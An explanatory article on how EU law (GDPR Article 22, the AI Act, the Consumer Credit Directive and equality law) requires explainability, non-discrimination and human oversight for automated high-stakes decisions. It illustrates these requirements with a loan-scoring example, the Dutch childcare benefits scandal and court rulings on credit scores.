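# Explainability, non-discrimination and human oversight as legal requirements for high-stakes AI decisions

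## What do the three requirements ask for, and why were they made law?

Banks, employers, universities and public agencies in the European Union use software to help decide whom to lend to, hire, admit or pay. A *high-stakes decision* is one that has legal or similarly serious effects on a person. EU law sets three requirements for such decisions: the organisation must be able to explain them, they must not discriminate, and a competent person must be able to oversee the software and overturn the result. These requirements come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data, the AI Act, which treats AI systems as products, and the EU's equality directives.

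Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a €10,000 loan and the bank's software refuses it a few seconds later. An explanation would show her which facts counted against her, and she might then notice that the bank has recorded two missed payments when she missed only one. The ban on discrimination would entitle her to the same treatment as a man with the same finances, and would also let her challenge a neutral-looking rule that puts women at a disadvantage without good reason. Human oversight would mean that someone at the bank could reopen the file and grant the loan if they disagreed with the refusal. The explanation is of little use to her unless someone can act on it, and the reviewer also needs it to judge whether the refusal was right.

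The AI Act calls the firm that develops the software and sells it under its own name the *provider*, and the bank that uses it the *deployer*. The woman is the *affected person*. A bank that builds a system for its own use is both provider and deployer.

### How a scoring model reaches a decision

Software of this kind usually contains a scoring model. The developer starts with records of past cases, each with inputs (income, time in the current job, missed payments) and a label for the outcome, here "repaid" or "defaulted". Logistic regression, a common and simple design, gives each input a weight. The model adds the weighted inputs to get a sum *s* and converts it into a probability of default, *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)). Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the recorded outcomes as closely as possible.

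In an example with invented weights, every applicant starts with a score of −3.0. Each missed payment adds 0.8, and less than a year in the current job adds 0.5. The woman has two missed payments and a new job, so her score is −0.9, which gives a default probability of 29%.

The bank needs a threshold to turn that number into a decision. If it earns €1,000 on a loan that the customer repays and loses €4,000 on one that fails, it breaks even at a probability of 20%, so it refuses everyone above that, including her. If the bank had correctly recorded her one missed payment, her probability would have been 15% and she would have got the loan. Even with the error, she would have got it from a bank that lost only €2,000 on a failed loan, because the break-even point would then be 33%. The weights come from data, but people at the bank choose the threshold. More powerful models replace the simple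 sum with hundreds of decision trees or a neural network, so there is no longer a short list of weights from which people can read the reasons.

A model also reproduces whatever the labels record. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) describes a British medical school that wrote a program in the 1980s to sort its applicants, using admission files from earlier years as examples. The program marked down women and people with an immigrant background because the staff who made the earlier selections had done the same. The choice of label can also disadvantage some groups. An employer who defines a good worker as one who is rarely late will disadvantage people who live far from work, who in some cities are disproportionately immigrants.

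### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and a scoring model helped select the files. The Dutch state pays part of a family's childcare costs in advance, from a third for high earners to 96% for the poorest, and settles the exact amount afterwards. A family that loses its entitlement must therefore repay the money, and poor families owe the most. The government pursued benefit fraud increasingly severely from 2011, and in 2013 the tax authorities introduced the scoring model, which they called the risk classification model. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reconstructs how the model worked from an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority and from parliamentary papers.

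The developers compared past applications that officials had classed as correct with those classed as incorrect, and derived several dozen risk factors, each worth a number of points. The more a new application resembled the incorrect ones, the higher its score. The system automatically approved low-scoring applications and sent the highest-scoring ones to a civil servant. One factor was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants without Dutch citizenship scored higher, so they were treated unequally before any official opened a file.

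The government replied to Amnesty International that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. This is hard to accept, since an input that raises the risk score is a risk factor. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later analysed all applications from 2014 and 2018. According to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022), the institute found that parents of foreign descent were on average up to twice as likely as others to face checks. Because the institute measured descent rather than citizenship, its figure also includes naturalised parents and reflects any other factor correlated with origin.

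There was formally human oversight, because a civil servant reviewed each flagged file. But payments stopped as soon as the model selected a family, before the review. The civil servant was not told why the score was high and so could not tell a sound flag from a bad one, which removed most of the review's value. The authorities also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of their new methods, which gave them a motive to find fraud.

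The penalties were out of proportion to the mistakes. The authorities could reclaim everything a family had received, often tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature on a childcare contract. If a parent with a fraud label had to repay more than €3,000, the authorities added a finding of "deliberate intent or gross negligence" without checking, and the parent could no longer repay in instalments. Families lost homes and jobs. Parents who asked which information was wrong or which document was missing often got no answer, so they could not correct even a simple error. In the Tweede Kamer debate *Toeslagenouders die benadeeld worden omdat hun dossiers niet worden verstrekt* (2026), the Socialist MP Jimmy Dijk recalled that some parents had gone to the tax office on 11 November 2019 to demand their files. The debate, held more than six years later, was about parents who still did not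 have theirs.

Four government advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could quickly push people into serious financial trouble. The affair became public in 2018. A parliamentary committee called the injustice unprecedented in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the next month. Another inquiry reported in February 2024 that the same thing could happen again unless officials changed how they regard people's constitutional rights, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

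The number of people the affair harmed is still disputed. By the end of 2025 the state had recognised 43,753 parents as victims, out of nearly 70,000 whose cases it had assessed in full, according to the finance ministry's answers in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). Recognised parents receive at least €30,000 and on average about €40,400, and the whole operation had cost some €6.9 billion by then. The full assessment recognised 14,805 parents whom a quick first test had rejected. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven sources close to the assessments, reported that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarises the sources' account.

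The state secretary responsible, Sandra Palmen, called that report incorrect and incomplete in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). She wrote that the postal records show only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how the parent answered. She refused to reopen the assessments, so the number of victims will probably remain disputed. That number covers victims of the whole affair, not only those harmed by the model. Amnesty International describes the model as a small part of the scandal, alongside harsh rules and rigid readings of the law, and no source separates the harm the model caused from the rest.

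Compensation for losses beyond the standard payments has been slow. Parents had filed more than 20,000 such claims by June 2026, and the government wants to settle them all by the end of 2027. Nieuws.nl's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reported that in September the foundation handling many of them was closing about 300 a month and needed to close at least 675. On 2 December 2026 the country's highest administrative court found that about 16,000 parents were still waiting and that it could not set a realistic deadline. The Raad van State's *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen* (2026) adds that the agency will owe no penalty for late decisions on these claims until June 2027, because penalties were no longer speeding up decisions.

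Even the reasons are still disputed. One mother suspected that her file contained the old "intent or gross negligence" label, and the benefits agency told her only that it had found none. The Raad van State's *Dienst Toeslagen moet meer informatie geven over bestaan ‘Opzet/Grove Schuld’-kwalificatie* (2026) explains the court's ruling of 25 November that the agency must show how and in which systems it searched, even when the file holds nothing to hand over. On the same day, a court in The Hague held the state liable to the children of another mother, from whom the authorities had reclaimed large sums over eight years. Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* reports that the judges stressed the case was exceptional.

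### From the French law of 1978 to the AI Act

The legal ideas are much older than the Dutch model. In January 1978 France passed a law on computing and civil liberties, after an outcry over a plan to link government files on citizens. The law barred courts from basing any judgment of someone's behaviour on an automated profile, and barred other public and private bodies from basing one on such a profile alone. It also gave people the right to know and contest the reasoning behind automated results used against them.

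Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive spread a version of this across the Union. It gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated evaluation of, for example, their creditworthiness or performance at work. The drafters worried that officials would defer to a computer's result because it looked objective. A separate article let people ask about the logic involved. The GDPR replaced the directive in 2018 and kept the right in Article 22, which names safeguards that let a person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

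The word "solely" left a gap, and the Dutch case came close to it because a civil servant reviewed the flagged files, so the authorities could say that a human had decided. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, whose seven non-binding requirements included transparency, non-discrimination and human oversight. The AI Act of 2024 turned much of this into binding duties for *high-risk AI systems*, which can include software that only assists a human decision-maker. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed those duties. The European Commission's *AI Act* page justifies the law by citing a problem the Dutch parents faced. Often nobody can find out why a system reached its result, which makes it hard to tell whether it unfairly disadvantaged someone applying for a job or a public benefit.

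Data protection law applies to the use of personal data and gives individuals rights against the organisation that uses them, such as the bank in the loan example. The AI Act works like the rules for lifts or medical devices. It puts most duties on the provider, who must test and document the system and design it for human oversight before selling it, and some on the deployer. Equality law forbids certain treatment and effects in fields such as work and access to services, whether a manager or a model produced them, and lets the victim go to court.

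The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights ranks above all of these laws. It binds the EU's institutions, and the member states when they apply EU law. It protects human dignity, personal data, equality and access to an effective remedy, and requires the EU's own administration to give reasons for its decisions. Courts interpret the other laws in line with the Charter and can strike down or set aside rules that conflict with it.

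### The reasons for the requirements, and an objection

The oldest argument is that dignity requires letting people answer for themselves when their livelihood is at stake, and not treating them purely as instances of a profile. On this view, the applicant is owed reasons and a hearing even if the model is more accurate than any loan officer. The other arguments depend on results. People can contest a decision only if they know its grounds, as the Dutch parents learned. Contesting decisions exposes errors, such as the second missed payment, which the bank also has an interest in correcting. And if a named person must be able to justify and reverse the outcome, an organisation cannot blame the computer. These arguments from results can be tested. If explanations turn out to be misleading, or reviewers approve everything without scrutiny, they become much weaker, leaving only the argument from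 dignity intact.

Critics object that human decisions are opaque and biased too, so it is odd to ask more of machines. There is good evidence for their premise. At the British medical school, the bias came from the staff. Amnesty International recounts that the Dutch officials, also without needing a model, investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants after a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality. A program can even be easier to examine than a committee, since an investigator can run the same application through it twice, changing only the applicant's sex.

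But that advantage exists only if someone has access to the program and a duty to examine it, and securing that access and duty is much of the requirements' purpose. A model also applies its mistake to every applicant, while a prejudiced loan officer affects only the applicants they handle. And human and automated decisions are hard to separate in practice. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that people may follow a computer's advice blindly, or follow it to reduce their own responsibility, so partly automated decisions carry many of the same risks as fully automated ones.

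The objection is stronger against human oversight, because the person who is supposed to catch the model's bias may share it. It is weaker against explanation and equal treatment, where it mostly supports holding human officials to the same requirements. Amnesty International took this position when it asked the Dutch government to tell people the logic and expected consequences of decisions about them, regardless of how much a human was involved.

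## Which decisions do the rules cover?

Whether Article 22 of the GDPR covers a decision depends on how the organisation makes it, while the AI Act's coverage depends mainly on what the provider built the software to do. Both laws can cover the same decision, such as an automatic loan refusal by a trained model, but each also covers decisions that the other does not. The AI Act applies only to systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output, according to the definition in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A points table that bank staff wrote by hand is not such a system, but Article 22 still applies if the bank's computer uses the table to refuse applicants automatically.

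### Article 22 of the GDPR

The right in Article 22 not to be subject to automated decisions applies only if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person.

The GDPR does not define "decision", but according to its preamble the term may include a "measure". The automated processing can include *profiling*, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their finances, health, reliability or performance at work. Human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if it is meaningful, so having a clerk merely click "confirm" is not enough.

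A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights, for instance by ending a contract or refusing a social benefit. The preamble's examples of similarly significant effects are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. The EU's data protection authorities add university admissions in their guidelines. A film recommendation would not normally qualify.

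An organisation may still take such a decision in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

The right to human intervention and the article's other safeguards apply under the contract and consent exceptions. Consent is a weak basis where the applicant has no real choice, as in most job applications. The contract exception has caused more argument because it requires automation to be necessary, and a human could make almost any decision that software makes. Under the authorities' guidelines, automation is not necessary if an effective and less intrusive method exists. On a strict reading of this test, a bank that could afford loan officers would struggle to justify refusing people automatically. But the authorities accept that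 an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post may need software to produce a shortlist.

If a decision is based on especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, the organisation also needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

### Why a credit score can be a decision

Companies that calculated scores could once argue that Article 22 did not apply to them, because somebody else decided how to use the score. The Court of Justice of the EU rejected that argument on 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21, which concerned SCHUFA, a German credit information agency.

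A bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA sent it a poor score for her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but it treated the individual inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers, the banks, made the decisions. Hesse's data protection authority took no further action, so she sued the authority. The administrative court in Wiesbaden then asked the Court of Justice whether the score was itself a decision.

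The Court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated profiling. In finding that the score significantly affects the applicant, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a poor score leads a bank to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

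The Court reasoned mainly that the opposite answer would have left a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic to the applicant, because it had decided nothing. The bank would have to explain it but could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The bank could also avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign the refusal. The Court added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if the affected person never objects.

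The judgment leaves open how much reliance is "strong". A lender that refuses almost everyone below a certain score clearly meets the test, and one that treats the score as a minor factor does not. For lenders in between, the best evidence would be their own figures, such as the share of low-scoring applicants who still got a loan. It is also unclear how far the ruling extends to scores that stay inside one organisation, since SCHUFA passed its scores to other companies. The Court's worry about evasion applies equally to a bank that scores applicants itself and has its own staff sign the refusals.

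The word "solely" matters less for consumer loans under a newer law, the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive. Member states had to apply it from 20 November 2026, and it lets consumers request human intervention whenever their creditworthiness assessment *involves* automated processing of personal data.

### The AI Act's list of high-risk uses

The AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI that is itself a product, or a safety component of one, if the product already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which include most of the high-stakes decisions about jobs, credit, benefits and education.

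In education, Annex III lists software that decides on admissions, evaluates learning outcomes or watches for cheating in tests. In employment, it lists software that filters applications, evaluates candidates, or makes decisions on promotion or dismissal. It also covers software that assesses people's creditworthiness, unless it is used to detect financial fraud, and software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The other entries cover areas such as biometrics, policing, migration and the courts.

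Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, including because it does not materially influence the decision. The system must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate applications.
- It improves the result of work a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter.
- It detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, such as a teacher's unusual marks, without replacing or influencing the earlier assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
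- It only prepares for an assessment, for example by translating or indexing documents.

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, so it cannot qualify for the exemption. Software that sorts CVs by language may qualify, but software that ranks the candidates does not, because it evaluates them using their personal data, which is profiling. Nearly every scoring model for credit or benefits also profiles people, however small its part in the final decision.

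The provider judges whether the exemption applies. It must document that assessment before selling the system and register the system in a public EU database. The Commission proposed dropping the registration duty, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, keeps it in a simpler form. Providers must still state which of the four conditions they rely on, but no longer have to summarise their grounds. Outsiders can therefore see that a provider has claimed an exemption, but only the authorities can demand the file containing its reasons.

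Article 6(5) required the Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026, with practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. The Commission missed the deadline, and in July 2026 the legislators still gave delayed guidance as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. The guidelines would not bind a court even once they were final.

### When the AI Act's duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but will now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in products, they will apply from 2 August 2028. Two of the main reasons for the delay were that technical standards were late and national authorities were not yet in place.

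Many existing systems will be exempt from the duties for longer. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system that was already on the market or in use before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the Act's preamble, every identical copy is treated as having the same date as the first. A company that sells its first copy of a CV-ranking program in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same version in 2029 without meeting the high-risk duties.

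Much therefore depends on what counts as a significant change. The AI Act's original preamble equates it in substance with a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not foresee in its initial conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. This definition is hard to apply to old systems, which may never have had such an assessment. Banks regularly retrain credit models on new data. If retraining does not count as a significant change, an old model could stay outside the high-risk rules for many years.

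Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities, including the companies that supply the software, must take the necessary steps to comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. This deadline appears in a paragraph about older systems, so it ends an exemption that could otherwise last indefinitely and doesn't postpone the rules for new systems. A benefits agency that introduces a newly developed system in January 2028 must comply immediately, and an agency with an old system must comply earlier than 2030 if the design changes significantly. A separate date, 31 December 2030, applies to AI in the EU's large databases for borders and justice.

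The postponement also raises a question about when Article 86 applies. This article lets an affected person ask the deployer to explain certain decisions based on a high-risk system. The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which falls under the general starting date in Article 113, so formally the article has applied since 2 August 2026.

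Article 86 probably gives nobody a usable right yet. It covers decisions based on a "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", but Article 6, which makes a listed system high-risk, does not apply until December 2027. Even if the list alone were enough to make a system high-risk, Article 111(2) limits how the whole Act, including Article 86, applies to "operators" of older high-risk systems, and the Act counts deployers as operators. Every system in use today will be an older system in December 2027. On this reading, a private bank that keeps its present model unchanged would never owe an explanation under Article 86, and its customers would have to rely on other laws, chiefly the GDPR.

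### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The GDPR may change too. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting the first two paragraphs of Article 22 as part of its *data omnibus proposal*, a package of amendments to EU data laws. The *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a working draft from the Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate, gives the wording. Article 22 currently sets out a right followed by exceptions. The new version would instead allow organisations to take solely automated decisions only on one of the three existing grounds. The words "right not to be subject" would disappear, but the rewrite might change little in practice because the Court already treats Article 22 as a prohibition.

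The second, more important change is that a decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have taken it. As the authorities read the current law, a bank must show that it needs to automate the decision. Under the proposal, it would in effect only have to show that it needs to make the decision, and every lender needs to decide whether an applicant is likely to repay. The Commission's stated aim was legal certainty, and the argument has some merit, because the strict reading leaves the contract exception with little use. Applicants could still ask for a human to intervene afterwards, but many more of them would first receive a refusal that no person had considered.

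The *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objected that the rewrite would let companies justify automated decisions more easily wherever a contract is involved. It welcomed the Council's draft of 20 February 2026, which deleted the rewrite and the recital explaining it, and urged negotiators not to reopen the article.

The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft of 21 May, returns to the subject in a reworked recital. The recital restates the right not to be subject to automated decisions, but adds that an organisation is not barred from automating a decision just because a human could take it. A recital cannot change an article by itself, but courts use recitals to interpret unclear words such as "necessary". This one would give lenders much of what the Commission had proposed.

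The governments had planned to agree their position in June, but Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus*, an update from the Czech industry association AAVIT. They reached agreement on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, lists the main aims as keeping the definition of personal data, making it easier to train AI and updating the rules on cookies, and does not include Article 22 among them.

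Parliament seems more protective of the existing safeguards. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft in June that largely preserves an earlier draft's protections on automated decisions. But the political groups were still far apart in early October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and can negotiate with the Council only after that. The present Article 22 applies until they agree on a new text and it takes effect.

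### Four cases

The benefit fraud flag is the hardest of the four cases below to classify. If a flag only sends a file to an official, the agency can argue that the software has decided nothing. In the Dutch childcare case, however, the flag itself stopped the payments, which was a serious effect whatever the official later concluded. The AI Act's exception for detecting financial fraud applies only to the entry on creditworthiness, so it does not exempt software that checks benefit claims. An agency could still argue that choosing files for inspection is different from assessing eligibility, but that argument is weak if the flag leads directly to a suspended or reclaimed benefit.

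In the CV case, the recruiter's review protects only the candidates whose CVs the recruiter opens. If nobody looks below the top 50, the software has in effect rejected everyone else.

EU law on ethnic discrimination already covers all four cases. The table shows when Article 22 and the AI Act's high-risk duties apply.

| Case | Article 22 GDPR, since 25 May 2018 | AI Act, for new systems from 2 December 2027 | AI Act, for systems already in use by then |
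|---|---|---|---|
| Automated loan refusal | Applies. The bank needs an exception, usually contract or consent. | High-risk: creditworthiness | Only after a significant design change |
| CV ranking read by a recruiter | Applies if the recruiter draws strongly on the ranking or never opens low-ranked CVs, subject to the open question about in-house scores | High-risk: recruitment. Profiling rules out the exemption. | Private employer: only after a significant design change. Public authority: by 2 August 2030 at the latest. |
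| Benefit fraud flag | Applies if the flag itself stops payment, and probably if officials nearly always follow it | High-risk if the agency uses it to assess eligibility or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Exam grading | Applies if the mark stands without meaningful review and has serious consequences, such as losing a university place | High-risk: evaluating learning outcomes. A fixed answer key is not an AI system. | Private school: only after a significant design change. Public authority: by 2 August 2030 at the latest. |

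## What must an explanation of a decision contain?

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets people ask an organisation for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about them. This is part of the *right of access*, which lets people find out what data an organisation holds on them and how it uses that data. The right to information about the logic applies at least to the solely automated decisions in Article 22. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the phrase required an explanation of the individual decision or only a general description of the software. In February 2025, the Court of Justice decided that the organisation must explain how it actually used the person's data to reach the result, in terms an ordinary reader can follow. National courts are still working out how much detail this requires. Newer EU laws have added further duties to explain.

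### The dispute over a right to explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people safeguards such as the right to contest a decision, but it does not mention an explanation. The right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in recital 71, which is part of the GDPR's non-binding preamble.

Goodman and Flaxman argued in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (2017) that the GDPR would in effect let people demand an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them. They thought the explanation would at least have to show how the inputs relate to the predictions, so that someone could tell, for example, whether the model was less likely to recommend a loan for a member of a minority.

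Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied the same year in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They distinguished a general description of how a system works from the reasons for a particular decision, and argued that the GDPR guaranteed only the description. The European Parliament had proposed writing a right to an explanation into the article itself, but the final text left it out. Articles 13 and 14, like Article 15, use the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved", but they apply it to notices that an organisation must send when it collects data or soon afterwards. Usually no decision has been made by then, so the phrase can only mean a general description in those two articles. Wachter and her colleagues argued that it should mean the same in Article 15.

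Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017), based the right on the articles themselves, so the recital's weak status did not matter. They argued that information is meaningful if it enables the person who receives it, usually someone without technical training, to use their rights. They also doubted that explaining how a model works in general could be separated from explaining a particular decision. Someone who knows how a model works can put in their own data and see why they were refused. This works for the loan model, with its short list of weights, but much less well for a model with hundreds of decision trees.

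The timing argument was good for Articles 13 and 14 but weak for Article 15, because people can request access at any time, including after a decision has gone against them.

### The €10 phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company challenged the order in court, claiming trade secret protection.

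In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that the company had broken the GDPR. The company had told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but she could not work out from this how the score had come about. The ruling became final, but the company told her nothing more. The City of Vienna was responsible for enforcing the ruling but refused because it thought the company had already done enough. CK then sued the city in the Administrative Court of Vienna.

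That court found clear signs that the company's information was false. The score it had disclosed to CK showed very good credit standing, while the profile behind the refusal rated her as unable to afford €10 a month. The court had to decide exactly what the company must hand over, so it appointed an expert, who listed four things as the minimum:

- the personal data used for each factor in the score, such as date of birth, address and sex
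- the mathematical formula
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value

The intervals matter because scoring models often group people. If everyone aged 30 to 39 received the same number of points, CK would need to know the group's age limits to check whether the company had put her in the right group.

The expert also wanted CK to be able to check that the information was true. The company would have to list scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024), whose advice does not bind the Court, adds in his opinion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that the expert asked for at least 25 comparable cases, with names included. A made-up formula might reproduce CK's score but would be unlikely to reproduce all the others. However, the check would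 also have revealed those people's finances to CK.

### What the Court of Justice required

The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation", both of how the automated mechanism works and of the result it produced. Its main argument was that the information is meant to let people state their view and contest the decision, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it. The Court also used recital 71 as a guide to interpreting Article 15. It took an approach close to that of Selbst and Powles and rejected the main conclusion of Wachter and her colleagues.

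A company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The word "actually" mattered in CK's case because the explanation she had received did not fit the refusal. The Court held that if the company had never given her the profile it produced for the phone operator, she could obtain it through the right of access. The company would also have to explain why that profile differed from the good score it had reported to her.

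The Court of Justice held that a company cannot answer such a request by merely sending a complex formula or by describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. CK therefore could not insist on everything in the expert's list, though Richard de la Tour had noted that a company may volunteer the details of its algorithm if it also explains them. The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from giving an explanation.

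The judgment is less clear about weights. Its English text says the person must be able to understand *which* of their data the company used. The press release on the case, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that they must also be able to understand *how* the company used them. The Advocate General had gone further and wanted companies to disclose their criteria and the weighting of each. Without some idea of weight, a list of inputs has limited use. The woman in the loan example would learn that the bank considered her missed payments and her time in her job, but not that the two missed payments counted three times as much against her as the new job.

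The Court suggested that, for a credit profile, a national court could accept an explanation of how far a change in the person's data would have changed the result. Computer scientists call this a *counterfactual explanation*. In the loan example, the bank could truthfully tell the woman that she would have received the loan with one missed payment instead of two. It could also tell her that with a year or more in her job, her default probability would have been 19.8%, just under the 20% threshold.

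Both statements are true, but only the one about missed payments reveals the bank's mistake, since she had missed just one. If the bank mentioned only her job, she might wait a year and apply again without discovering the error. A single counterfactual therefore cannot replace a list of the data the bank used. The Court treated checking the accuracy of those data as a separate part of the right of access, so an applicant should ask for both a counterfactual and the list.

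Checking the explanation itself is harder. Richard de la Tour wanted the information to be complete enough for the person to verify that the stated method led to the result. The Court did not repeat that test. It required a true explanation but did not say how someone in CK's position could recognise a false one. CK had an unusual advantage because the good score she was told about obviously contradicted the refusal. A customer would find it much harder to detect a false explanation that matched the refusal.

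### Trade secrets

Credit agencies often refuse to explain a score because they regard the method as a trade secret. EU law defines a trade secret as information that is not generally known, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has made reasonable efforts to keep secret. Austrian law, as a rule, excluded the right of access altogether wherever access would compromise a business or trade secret, rather than protecting such information case by case.

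The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure covers other people's personal data, so the Vienna court could examine the expert's comparison cases without showing them to CK.

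The Vienna court had pointed out that, under this arrangement, a person who never sees the disputed information cannot use it to challenge the decision and must trust someone else's check. That check is only as good as the authority's technical staff and the time they have. The Advocate General expected such conflicts to be rare, because companies do not have to disclose their algorithms. He was probably too optimistic, because credit agencies also claim secrecy for the weights, which are the most informative part for a customer.

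### What SCHUFA must explain

Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court, dealt with weights on 21 October 2026, when it ruled on four people's claims against the credit agency SCHUFA. In one of the cases, described in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026), SCHUFA sent a man a letter in 2023 with a table of every score it had passed to its customers in the previous year. For each score, it rated several types of data on a scale from "++" downwards. His probability of meeting his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% in scores sent to the same bank, and the letter gave no reason for the difference.

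The appeal court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to disclose the weights of the criteria that most influenced the score. The Federal Court of Justice overturned that judgment and sent all four cases back to Dresden. SCHUFA formally won, but the court's reasoning was less favourable to it. If a score counts as an automated decision, SCHUFA must explain the criteria by which it rates each type of data and how it weights the types against each other. A list of data types with ratings is not enough. SCHUFA must also address obvious anomalies, such as widely differing scores. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, reports that the judges rejected the agency's general claim that explaining its weighting would reveal a protected algorithm.

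The customer must first show that the score had consequences. The court held that SCHUFA owes this explanation only if another company relied heavily on the score in deciding whether to make, continue or end a contract. This requirement would probably exclude the "base score", which SCHUFA says it calculates only for the person's own information. Customers rarely know how a bank reached its decision, so the judges eased the burden of proof. The customer need only show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company made an unfavourable decision around the same time. SCHUFA must then rebut the presumption that the score was decisive. Pfitzer notes that six German appeal courts had demanded more from customers.

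*Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026), a commentary on the rulings, treats the presumption as progress but objects that people can look inside the scoring method only after it has harmed them. This is a real drawback, because someone planning to apply for a mortgage can obtain their data and correct mistakes but cannot find out in advance which entries matter most. But it stems largely from the GDPR, which requires information about the logic "at least" for Article 22 decisions. The Court of Justice had already held that a credit score counts as such a decision only if a third party relies heavily on it.

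### Duties under the AI Act and the Consumer Credit Directive

Under Article 86 of the AI Act, affected persons can ask for an explanation only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role "in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision taken", as quoted in SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). The decision need not be solely automated, so an employer whose recruiter chose from a ranked list would have to explain what the ranking contributed and the main elements of the recruiter's choice. The article applies only where other EU law does not already give the person this right, so it mostly matters for decisions in which a human played a real part.

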